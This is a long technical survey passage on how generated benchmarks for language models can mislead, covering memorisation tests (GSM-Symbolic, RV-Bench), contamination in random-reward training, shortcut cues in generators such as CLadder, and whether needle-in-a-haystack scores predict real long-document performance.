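Srivastava and colleagues report that models scoring over 90% on fixed benchmarks such as GSM8K score only about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks, and conclude that the fixed benchmarks overstate reasoning ability. But the hard generated tasks include Sudoku and Boolean satisfiability, which have little in common with GSM8K's grade-school word problems. The gap shows that these tasks are harder, but provides almost no evidence about memorisation.

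### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

GSM-Symbolic makes a much closer comparison, because each of its templates comes from a published GSM8K question. Mirzadeh and colleagues arranged the variants in 50 sets of 100, with one variant of each question per set. If the original questions had no advantage, the original score would look like one more draw from the 50 set scores. The last column shows how far it lies from their average, in standard deviations:

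| Model | Original questions | Average of 50 fresh sets | Standard deviation between sets | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 3.56 | 3.3 |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87% | 79.1% | 2.99 | 2.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.38 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.87 | 0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 1.58 | −0.9 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues instead tested whether the average of the 50 sets differs from the original score, and found significant differences for the great majority of models. For Phi-3.5-mini, the standard error of that average is 3.38/√50, or about 0.48 points, so the gap of 5.9 points is about 12 standard errors. But this test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions and could easily have been several points higher or lower by chance.

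In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argue for a test that allows for chance in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not significant under those assumptions. But a test that treats the two sets as unrelated loses some power because it ignores the pairing between them. Comparing the original score with the 50 set scores keeps the pairing, and on that comparison chance is a poor explanation for Phi-2's gap but a reasonable one for Phi-3.5-mini's.

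Twenty-one of the 25 models did better on the originals, but this is also weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. All the models answered the same 100 questions, so if those were slightly easier than their variants, most models would do better on them even without having memorised them.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed names and numbers separately. With only new names, accuracy stayed close to the original score, while new numbers lowered it more. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, because new names leave the correct answer unchanged, but so would harder arithmetic. The variants have somewhat more three-digit answers and fewer one- and two-digit answers than GSM8K. In a separate check, two models added numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly, so errors in addition probably explain little of the drop. Still, because the numbers are distributed slightly differently,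 even a reliable gap doesn't prove memorisation.

Other versions of the benchmark change the problem itself. One adds two conditions to each problem. Gemma2-9B-it fell to 41.8% on this version, while o1-preview scored 94.0%, slightly above its 92.7% on the ordinary variants. Another version adds an irrelevant remark. In one example, Oliver picks 44, 58 and 88 kiwis, and five of them are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted those five and answered 185. On this version, o1-preview scored 77.4% and Phi-3-mini 18.0%. Both versions test how models handle longer problems and distraction, so these results can't be used to measure memorisation.

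All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest showed little or no reliable gap on the ordinary variants. For the models whose scores do change significantly, later research considered reliance on the exact wording, trouble tracking objects' attributes, and arithmetic as possible causes. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* retests the original claims on frontier models from 2026.

### Using other models to correct for difficulty

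If the fresh questions are harder, they should be harder for other models too. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use this to separate difficulty from memorisation:

```
check(model, published, fresh, reference_models):
    score the reference models on both sets
    fit a curve that predicts the published score from the fresh score
    expected = the curve's value at this model's fresh score
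    gap = this model's published score - expected
    resample models and questions to estimate the uncertainty
    return gap, uncertainty
```

In one example, a model scores 60% on the fresh set. The published set is harder, so the curve predicts a score of 37% on it, but the model scores 72%. The estimated inflation is therefore 35 points, whereas comparing the two scores directly would give a gap of only 12.

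Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. It detected 98% of the models that scored higher on those questions than on new ones of the same kind. The best earlier method detected 71%, even with the unrealistic advantage of thresholds tuned on questions known to be clean.

Since the method compares each model with others, it will miss memorisation that inflates all their scores equally. Dekoninck and colleagues also had to generate new questions with GPT-4 Turbo, and these may differ in style from the originals. If a published set came from a generator, the evaluator can run the same generator again and hardly needs the correction.

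### Changing more than names and numbers

Hong, Wu and colleagues, in *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, apply random values to harder problems. Their benchmark, RV-Bench, has 115 question programs from MATH, a set of competition problems, and 115 from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. They rewrote the LeetCode problems as mathematics questions. Each program produced five new versions:

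| Model | MATH, original | MATH, new values | LeetCode, original | LeetCode, new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 92.5% | 80.0% | 72.2% |
| o3-mini | 97.4% | 92.5% | 82.6% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 76.7% | 61.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-It | 57.4% | 46.4% | 33.0% | 27.1% |

The errors cluster in a few templates. DeepSeek-R1 solved all 115 original MATH problems but got 43 of the 575 new versions wrong. Seven problems account for at least 28 of those errors, because the model solved at most one of the five new versions of each. Memorised answers could cause this, but so could templates that produce much harder numbers or change the answer format, which matters because scoring requires an exact text match. Hong and colleagues adjusted the difficulty by hand, yet one published example requires the model to factor an 18-digit number. An evaluator could learn more from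 inspecting those seven templates than from the average score.

The LeetCode results also make memorisation a less obvious explanation. Hong and colleagues chose these problems because models are unlikely to have been trained on them as mathematics questions, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount. However, the original problems are public, so they may still be in the models' programming data.

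*RE-IMAGINE* (2025) goes further and changes the calculation itself. It represents a problem as code, alters the code, and turns the altered code back into a question. A memorised solution method no longer gives the right answer. However, the new question may also be harder, so the evaluator again has to correct for difficulty.

A benchmark can also disguise the text of a question while keeping the reasoning the same. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. It replaces letters according to rules that an expert wrote for each puzzle. In Turkish, for example, the vowel in the suffix for "without" depends on the vowel before it, so letters that form a pair in that rule have to be replaced as a pair. The best scores fell from about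 0.59 on the original puzzles to 0.48 on the disguised ones.

Part of this drop may be due to the unfamiliar spelling. In a randomised trial with 172 people and six of the easier puzzles, those who received disguised versions scored 5.7 points lower than those who received the originals. Disguising the same puzzles lowered models' scores by 8.6 points on average, but reasoning models' scores fell by 5.8 points, about the same as people's. On these six puzzles, reasoning models show no clear sign of benefiting more than people do from seeing the original text.

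Khouja and colleagues also tested five puzzles that had not yet appeared online. Disguising them lowered scores by a comparable amount, although the models could not have memorised the answers. This is probably because the models already know something about the languages. Japanese and Finnish puzzles had some of the largest drops, at 0.59 each, and without the examples needed to solve a puzzle, GPT-4o still scored 0.08 on original text and 0.02 on disguised text. A gap between familiar and disguised text can come from general knowledge as well as from leaked questions, and testing unpublished questions in both forms separates these two causes.

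### Random rewards and Qwen's mathematics scores

Contaminated questions can also mislead researchers about training methods. In 2025, several studies reported that reinforcement learning improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training did little to improve the scores of Llama models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the Qwen models had already seen the test questions.

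They first showed each model only the opening 60% of a question and counted how often it wrote the remaining text exactly:

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024, 30 questions | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025, 30 questions | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also answered the same incomplete MATH-500 questions correctly 53.6% of the time. It can hardly have worked out these answers without the rest of each question, and it could not do the same on newer test sets. This is direct evidence of memorisation, and it doesn't require two sets of equal difficulty.

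Wu and colleagues then wrote a generator called RandomCalculation. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with 1 to 20 steps. Many answers have long decimals, such as 8586.00036544592, so a reward for exact answers would almost never be positive. They instead used a reward that depends on how close the model's answer a is to the correct answer b:

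```
reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)
```

ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 200, an answer of 200.1 scores about 0.95 and an answer of 201 scores about 0.50.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 expressions and validated on 300 others, separately for 5-step and 10-step expressions. Correct rewards steadily improved its results until they exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

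Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards mainly helped the model retrieve memorised answers. The truncated questions support this well, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence because RandomCalculation and MATH-500 contain different kinds of problems. Random rewards might strengthen a habit that helps with competition problems but not with long calculations. Some of the original gain also came from offsetting the harm caused by the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message. The untrained model did much better without the template. A closer control would train the model with random rewards and then test it on new competition problems.

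### Publishing seeds to invite a leak

PARAMETR-Bench, a framework for generated science tasks, includes an experiment designed to cause contamination. In the framework's four main tasks, an AI agent analyses simulated physics data, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies. In 2026, the developer published the instances from one set of seeds, including the data files, so that web crawlers would be likely to collect them. A second set of seeds, with the same settings, remains private. If a future model does better on the public seeds than on the private ones, the published instances have probably entered its training data.

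The developer tested four models on both sets at the start to provide a baseline, because one set may happen to be slightly easier. The developer plans to test newer models after about a year, so there is no result on leakage yet.

The main weakness is that each set has only 16 instances, four seeds for each of four tasks. Graders check about 1,900 criteria per model and set, but one early mistake can make the model fail many of them, so the criteria aren't independent. If the standard deviation of scores across instances is 25 points, the experiment has 80% power only for gaps of about 25 points or more. Finding no gap would therefore be weak evidence that the model hadn't seen the public data.

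### When there is no gap

Too few questions can hide a real gap, and so can a ceiling. A model that can solve nearly every question anyway gains almost nothing from remembering some of them. But even a large test with room for improvement can only detect memorisation of whatever differs between the two sets:

| What is new in the fresh questions | What a reliable gap suggests, at equal difficulty | What no gap leaves open |
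|---|---|---|
| The wording | The model recognises the exact text | It may know the answer in any wording |
| The numbers | It remembers particular answers | It may have learned the template |
| The template | It has learned particular templates | It may have learned the whole task family |
| The rules | It depends on familiar rules | It may have trained on similar rules |

The problem about the shark and its remoras is an example of the case in the second row, because a model that has learned its template can solve every fresh version. TemplateGSM offers millions of problems for training models on templates. A model can also learn a whole family of problems from a public generator, as Qwen3.5-4B did with ArgGYM.

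Fresh seeds can't remove the advantage a model gains from practising on similar problems. That advantage doesn't matter if an evaluator only wants to know whether the model can add, but if a puzzle is supposed to measure general reasoning, practice on thousands of similar puzzles makes the score much harder to interpret.

Changing the structure of test questions can reveal some memorisation. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 word problems, each with one extra condition. The model's accuracy rose slightly on other templates with one extra condition but fell on problems with two. A test that used only new numbers and templates with one extra condition would have shown only the improvement.

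## How models learn the regularities of a generator

A generator makes fresh instances with the same sampling rules, rejection steps and templates as the published ones, and all of these can leave surface patterns in the questions. Such a pattern is a shortcut if it predicts the answer without the reasoning the question should test. A model that has learned a shortcut from published instances can also use it on fresh ones.

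### A cue that comes from the sampling

Consider a generator that states one fact, A, followed by some if-then rules, and asks whether C follows. With three letters, there are six possible rules: A can lead to B or C, B to A or C, and C to A or B. C follows if the rules include "if A, then C", or both "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". The generator picks between one and five of the six rules at random:

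| Rules stated | Possible sets of rules | Sets from which C follows | Share of "true" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

If each number of rules is equally common, a program that answers "true" whenever it counts at least three rules is right 79% of the time, without reading any of them. Replacing the letters with words from a list of 150 adjectives gives almost 200 million different questions, and the program is just as accurate on those. The program works because adding a rule can make C follow but never stop it from following.

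A rejection step may not remove the cue. In this example, 62% of all answers are "true". If the designer discards "true" instances at random until the answers are evenly split, the program's accuracy falls only to 78%. Rejection can also create a cue. If the generator keeps "true" instances only when the proof needs two rules, every question with a single rule has the answer "false". Templates also create a cue when a certain wording always goes with the same answer.

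### The same logic problems from two samplers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied a larger version of this task. Their questions contain 5 to 30 statements, such as "Alice is happy", and up to four times as many rules, each with one to three conditions. They trained BERT, an early and fairly small language model that answers without writing out steps. To check that the network was large enough, they also set its weights by hand. This version solved every question that takes up to ten steps.

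They sampled the questions in two ways. One sampler draws the facts and rules at random and then works out which statements follow. The other first decides at random which statements are true, then draws facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every possible question, and each supplied 560,000 for training and testing:

| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy, 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
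|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

The rules of logic and the range of sizes are the same in all four rows, so a model that had learned to reason correctly would do well in each. Training on both samplers gave high accuracy on both. But when the researchers slightly changed the second sampler so that statements had more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step questions was 55.2%.

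One cue was the number of rules. With the rules-first sampler, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of questions with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues made a balanced set in which half the answers were "true" at every number of rules up to 80. The model trained on the original questions scored 88.3% on six-step questions from the balanced set, down from 95.5% on the original six-step questions, which suggests that it had been using the number of rules. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on questions from the other sampler, compared with 57.3% for the model trained on the original questions, but most of the accuracy gap between the samplers remained.

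Other cues remained, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules, and they predict the label better in combination. Among questions with 15 facts, 90.8% were "true". Among those that also had 58 rules and an average rule length within a narrow range, the share was 99.1%. Only 0.9% of this last group are "false", so a generator has to make about 56 such questions for each one it keeps to balance the labels. Doing this for every combination of cues would be impractical.

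These results don't show that a current reasoning model would fail after a change of sampler, since such a model can work through the rules in writing. But problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true" because of logic, not a programming mistake, so most datasets of this kind will show the same pattern. A designer can stop models from exploiting it by asking for a proof instead of a yes-or-no answer, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou do, because a model can't work out a proof from the number of rules.

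### The CLadder audit

In 2023, Jin and colleagues released CLadder, which generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. More than 20 other studies have used its questions to test language models. A typical question might give recovery rates of 40% without a drug and 65% with it, and the solver has to decide whether taking the drug increases the chance of recovery. The question also describes a causal graph, which specifies what directly influences what. If healthier patients are more likely to take the drug, for example, comparing the two rates can be misleading, and the solver has to correct for health.

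*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used the generator to make 9,866 new questions of ten types. It found that a model can nearly always correctly answer questions about the average effect of a treatment by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease, even though some of these questions contain as many as seven probabilities.

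Reading the code of CLadder's generator reveals further patterns. In the version labeled easy, the topic of a question often reveals the direction of the effect. Another pattern involves collider bias, where two unrelated things seem related because both influence which cases we look at. For example, if a college admits applicants who are either talented or hard-working, its talented students may seem less hard-working than the others. In CLadder, the answer to whether one such thing affects the other is always "no", and the answer to the negated question is always "yes".

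Some of these patterns are also correct reasoning. Comparing the two probabilities is the right method if nothing influences both the treatment and the outcome. Someone who understands collider bias will also answer "no" every time. The generator is flawed because it makes too few questions, or none, on which the shortcut and the correct method give different answers.

### What a simple classifier can and can't explain

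Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs included the length of the question, the first, second and last probability, which of these was larger, and whether words such as "increase" or "not" appeared. It answered 87% of the questions correctly, about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol without extended reasoning, which scored 84.4%. With reasoning, the language models did better overall, but the results differ greatly by type:

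| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those who received it | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Indirect effect | 81.5% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

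The forest shows that a high overall score on CLadder doesn't require causal reasoning. But the forest's shortcuts can't explain how the language models scored above 93% on counterfactuals with fixed rules, because the forest did no better than guessing on those. The collider questions are also some evidence against the view that the models learned CLadder's patterns. They have the simplest pattern of all, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got only 69.7% of them right and GPT-5.2 with reasoning only 58.6%.

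Language models can quickly pick up whatever the questions have in common when they are fine-tuned. Four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters scored between 52.1% and 63.9% before training. After training on 2,000 public CLadder questions, all four scored above 80% on the new set, and after 16,000, above 94%. Clarke and colleagues argue that models of such different sizes would not improve at similar rates if they were learning to reason. This is suggestive, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether a model learned a shortcut or the correct calculation. The models may also have already seen some of the test questions. For example, the generator's standard settings allow only 432 different collider questions, and the public sets contain 41,748 questions in total.

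The case for earlier exposure is mostly circumstantial. Copies of CLadder are in many public repositories, and scores rise with a model's release date, from slightly above chance to over 90%. But newer models are better at most things, so the same trend would appear without any exposure. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report that o4-mini produced CLadder-style text unprompted, which is more direct evidence but covers only one model.

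### Deleting what the solution needs

A model that still answers correctly after an evaluator deletes essential information must be getting the answer from something else. Clarke and colleagues removed the background and the causal graph, separately and together, and accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points across five frontier models. They conclude that the models were not doing formal causal reasoning, which needs the graph.

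The small drop may have a simpler explanation. Without a graph, a sensible reader would assume that the drug affects recovery and nothing interferes, and would compare the two percentages. The generator rarely produces questions on which this fails, so the reader would still get most of them right. Models may still use the graph when they have it, since the small drop shows only that CLadder seldom tests whether they do.

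In a harsher test, the researchers removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% they expected from guessing. But 50% is too low a baseline when only one number is missing. If two percentages are each drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, someone who sees only one can correctly guess whether the other is larger 75% of the time.

This can't explain the result when all the numbers are removed, so in that case the models must have used the topic, the wording or everyday knowledge. A good reasoner who had to answer "yes" or "no" would use these too. The test therefore shows that the remaining text contains information about the answer, but not that the models rely on that information when they have the full question.

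Clarke and colleagues also deleted single tokens from questions and asked GPT-5.2 each version 100 times. Removing "hard" from "hard-working" in one question lowered its accuracy from 100% to about 0%. On a nearly identical question, certain deletions raised its accuracy from 8% to almost 100%. Answers that depend on such details are unreliable. However, GPT-5.2 scored 74.9% on this type of question without extended reasoning and 99.1% with it, so the same test with reasoning switched on might show much less sensitivity to deletions.

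*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) changed CLadder questions instead of deleting parts of them. Adding an assumption that overrides a stated fact lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The added step may explain part of this drop, but added steps can't fully explain the drop on GSM8K, because models did worse on altered three-step questions than on original seven-step ones.

### The gap on CounterBench

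The last part of the audit uses questions from another generator. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 questions about chains of events with nonsense names. In a shortened example, Nuv causes Druk, the absence of Druk causes Plog, and Plog causes Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. The answer is "yes", because without Nuv there is no Druk, and the absence of Druk causes Plog, which causes Wrox. Half of the answers are "yes".

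The first three rows of the table come from Clarke and colleagues, the others from Chen and colleagues:

| Who answered | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial models up to GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompt for a one-word answer | 48.6–52.2% |
| Random forest | Surface features | 79.1% |
| Four open models | Fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder questions | 59.2–71.5% |
| GPT-4o | Plain prompt | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | Step-by-step instructions for causal questions | 75.8% |
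| GPT-4o | A more detailed procedure with worked examples | 89.4% |
| Two doctoral students | Practice questions and guidelines beforehand | 97.75% |

Clarke and colleagues take the near-chance scores as evidence that the models' success on CLadder doesn't generalise. But GPT-4o scored 89.4% after suitable instructions, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the prompt. The model can carry out the reasoning, even if it doesn't find the method by itself.

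The request for a one-word answer can't be the only cause, because two of the commercial models scored near 50% even with reasoning switched on. One of them, GPT-5.5, scored 94.0% on CLadder's own counterfactuals with fixed rules. Random errors are unlikely to explain such a difference. The models may instead have read the questions in a way that leads to the same answer each time, for example by assuming that an event never occurs without its usual cause. A model that always answers "no" scores exactly 50%. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini gave one fixed answer throughout four of the five question types. Counting the "yes" and "no" answers of the newer models would show whether they did the same.

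The other scores also suggest that CLadder teaches more than patterns specific to its own generator. The fine-tuned models had started at about 50% on CounterBench, so some of what they learned carried over. The forest's 79.1% is puzzling, because it had failed on the CLadder questions that most resemble CounterBench. The two benchmarks probably share some surface cues, in which case CounterBench isn't a fully independent test.

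The audit shows that CLadder contains strong shortcuts and that a model can learn to score well on it from a few thousand examples, so a high score is weak evidence of causal reasoning. It gives less support for Clarke and colleagues' broader conclusion that shortcuts learned from exposure are the most likely explanation for the best models' scores. The results by question type are evidence against this as a general explanation, and the gap on CounterBench has other plausible causes.

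### Why an earlier check missed the shortcuts

According to Clarke and colleagues, CLadder was among the least vulnerable benchmarks in an earlier test for shortcuts. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the answers to 19 benchmarks from the words in the questions. On nine of them, the predictions scored above 0.2 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

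The two findings are compatible because the classifiers differ. Pacchiardi and colleagues mostly used counts of single words and word pairs, and their classifier adds up a weight for each. It can learn that "not" makes "no" more likely, but it can't learn to check whether the second percentage is larger than the first. The random forest received that comparison as one of its inputs. If the answers are about evenly split, its accuracy of 87% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.74.

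Jin and colleagues had also checked for surface cues by replacing nouns with nonsense words, which made almost no difference. This tests whether models rely on familiar topics, but it leaves the numbers unchanged, so it can't rule out shortcuts based on them.

### Auditing a generator

The experiments above suggest an audit with four tests:

```
audit(generator, model):
    train a simple classifier on surface features
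        and test it on fresh instances
    delete information that the solution needs
        and compare the model with the best guess from the rest
    change the sampler, but keep the rules and sizes
        and test the model again
    test the model on an independent generator
        for the same skill, with equally clear instructions
```

For the first test, the classifier needs to learn from the generator's own questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, show this for questions about images and videos. They hid the pictures, trained a language model on the text of four fifths of the questions, and scored it on the rest. Rotating the parts gave every question a score from a model that hadn't trained on it:

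| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, from templates | 24.7% | 42.7% | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench, from templates | 47.3% | 60.3% | 13.1 |
| MMMU, not from templates | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

The gain from training on a benchmark measures what the model learned from it, separately from what it already knew. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the pictures, probably from general knowledge. In VSI-Bench, which asks about rooms in videos, more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2, a pattern a model could learn from the benchmark.

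Brown and colleagues also fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points when it was tested with the video and by 18.8 points when it was tested without it, so most of the improvement may not depend on the video. A language model trained with reinforcement learning on a public generator could similarly improve by learning the generator's regularities.

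Random splits can make the classifier look better than it is, because questions about the same scene may appear in both the training and test sets. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene on the same side of the split, the score of their random forest on VSI-Bench fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. For a text generator, the evaluator can similarly hold out whole templates or topics.

For the second test, the accuracy of the best guess from the remaining information is a fairer baseline than 50%, as the question with one missing percentage shows. The evaluator can estimate this baseline by training the first test's classifier on the shortened questions.

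The third test is most informative if the new sampler produces questions on which the shortcut and the correct method give different answers. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. If 80% of the patients who take it are severe cases, compared with 20% of those who don't, then the overall recovery rate is 50% with the drug and 70% without it. Comparing these overall rates suggests that the drug does harm, although it helps both groups. A model that uses the first two probabilities as a shortcut will get such questions wrong, while one that corrects for severity will get them right.

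A change of sampler can also expose a shortcut that researchers built into a method. *Cambrian-S* (2025) includes a generated test in which a model counts one type of object in a long video. The generator joins videos of separate rooms into one lasting 10 to 120 minutes and adds up their counts. The method designed for this test splits the video wherever the picture changes unexpectedly, counts the objects in each part, and adds the results. This works only if the video never returns to a room.

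In *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing*, Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues (2025) played each 10-minute video several times in a row. The number of different objects stayed the same, but after five repeats the method's score fell from 42.0% to 0%.

In a companion test from *Cambrian-S*, a model must give the order in which an object appeared in four places. Udandarao and colleagues solved it with a program that keeps only the four frames that best match the object. The program's accuracy was 98.3% on 10-minute videos and about 95% on four-hour ones. Since videos 24 times as long were hardly any harder for this program, the size parameter doesn't measure long-term memory as the designers intended.

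A large drop in the fourth test is hard to interpret if the second generator uses different conventions, as the CounterBench results show. The evaluator can explain the conventions in the prompt, let the model write out its reasoning, and check whether the model gives the same answer every time. The evaluator should also run the simple classifier on this test. If the classifier also does well on the second generator, the two generators probably share cues.

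### Whether to keep the generator private

Clarke and colleagues conclude that it may not be possible to test powerful models with a generator whose examples are public. They suggest three options. A designer could make the generator so faithful to its subject that its output contains only real patterns, though they think this is unlikely to succeed. The designer could also withhold both the generator and its output, as the organisers of an earlier causal inference competition did with some success. If neither is practical, evaluators should always compare language models with a simple model trained on the public data.

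Withholding only the seeds isn't enough, since the public instances contain the same regularities. Withholding everything makes shortcuts much harder to learn, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Clarke and colleagues discovered the fixed answers to the collider questions by reading CLadder's code. Because the rules and sizes were public, Lawsen could show that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles have no solution. With a private generator, readers would have to trust that its designers had found such problems themselves. Testing a commercial model also weakens secrecy, because it usually means sending the questions to the company that runs the model.

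As a compromise, the designers can give the code to a few independent auditors while the benchmark is in use and publish it once a replacement is ready. They can also report the simple classifier's accuracy on each question type from the start, without releasing any questions. For CLadder, such a report would have shown that a model could score high on collider bias questions without causal reasoning, and that counterfactuals with fixed rules were much harder to answer from surface features.

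## Whether scores on generated tasks predict performance on natural ones

Even if a generator has none of the shortcuts that Clarke and colleagues found in CLadder, scores on its tasks can be poor predictors of performance on natural ones, such as answering questions about a real contract. Predictive validity is the extent to which scores on one test predict results on another. Long documents are a good case for studying it because context length, the amount of text in the prompt, is a size parameter that a generator can raise with few constraints. Adding filler makes the prompt longer without changing the question or answer.

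### From one needle to many

The simplest long-document test is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt introduced in 2023. The generator inserts one sentence, the needle, into a long text about other things, and the model has to recall it. The needle might be "The access code for Lisbon is 7401", placed 30% of the way into 100,000 tokens of essays, and the question would be "What is the access code for Lisbon?" The evaluator sets the length of the text and the position of the needle separately. The code is random and changes each time, so the model can't answer from its training data.

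Hsieh and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 with RULER. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025) counts 13 tasks in it, eight of them needle tasks. In terms of the Lisbon example, the main types are:

| Type | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Multiple keys | Find Lisbon's code among similar sentences about other cities |
| Multiple values | List all the codes that the text gives for Lisbon |
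| Multiple queries | Give the codes for several cities |
| Variable tracking | Follow a chain such as A = 7401, B = A, C = B and name every variable equal to 7401 |
| Aggregation | Name the most common words in the text |
| Question answering | Answer a question about one real paragraph among many others |

A reply counts as correct if it contains the right value. Like the addition checker, this rule would accept a reply that lists every code in the text.

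BABILong adds reasoning steps by scattering the sentences of a bAbI task through text from books, so the model has to find those sentences and combine them. The book text is easy to tell apart from bAbI's short sentences, which may help the model skip it. GSM-Infinite avoids this weakness by generating arithmetic word problems from a network of quantities in which the irrelevant quantities look just like the relevant ones. An evaluator can increase the number of operations and the length together, or keep the number of operations fixed and lengthen the problem with irrelevant quantities.

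### Needle scores and application scores

In *HELMET*, Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared such tests with applications by running 59 models on prompts of 8K to 128K tokens (K = 1,024). The applications include answering questions from retrieved Wikipedia passages, ranking passages by relevance, writing answers with citations, and learning from many examples to sort sentences into categories.

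The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation for 35 of the models at 128K tokens. This correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The original needle test did not correlate above 0.8 with any application category, and RULER's average score did not reach 0.85 with any. Tasks with distracting needles were better predictors than the plain needle test, and questions about retrieved passages predicted the other applications best.

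Individual models show how much a needle score can miss. These are results at 128K:

| Model | Needle test | Questions on retrieved passages | Ranking passages | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 100.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 59.5 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 100.0 | 57.3 | 14.6 | 3.1 |
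| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 59.7 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2-57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-57B have almost the same needle score, but Gemini is the best of the six models at ranking passages and Qwen2 is the worst.

A ceiling effect explains part of the low correlation. Suppose 25 of 35 models score 100% on a needle test, and the other ten are also the ten weakest on an application, in the same order. The needle test then ranks no two models in the wrong order, yet the rank correlation is only 0.80 because the test can't separate the top 25. Yen and colleagues found that most models scored either perfectly or near zero on the original needle test.

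Length also affects applications differently from needle tests. Llama-3.1-8B found every needle at every length, but its citation score fell from 36.3 at 8K to 2.9 at 128K. Its score for learning from examples rose from 71.3 to 83.9, because a longer prompt contains more examples. Extra text only makes the search longer in a needle test, but in an application it may contain something the model needs.

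The applications are not all good predictors of one another either. The paper lists full results for 22 models, and their scores at 128K give these rank correlations:

| Pair of tests | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Generated recall, questions on retrieved passages | 0.64 |
| Generated recall, ranking passages | 0.62 |
| Generated recall, learning from examples | 0.23 |
| Questions on retrieved passages, ranking passages | 0.82 |
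| Questions on retrieved passages, learning from examples | −0.08 |

"Generated recall" is the average score on three RULER needle tasks and one task that involves retrieving an entry from a long list of keys and values. It predicts performance on two of the applications moderately well and on the third hardly at all. The questions on retrieved passages, which use real text, predict the third no better. So a generated test may fail to predict performance on an application because the two require different skills, whether or not the text is natural.

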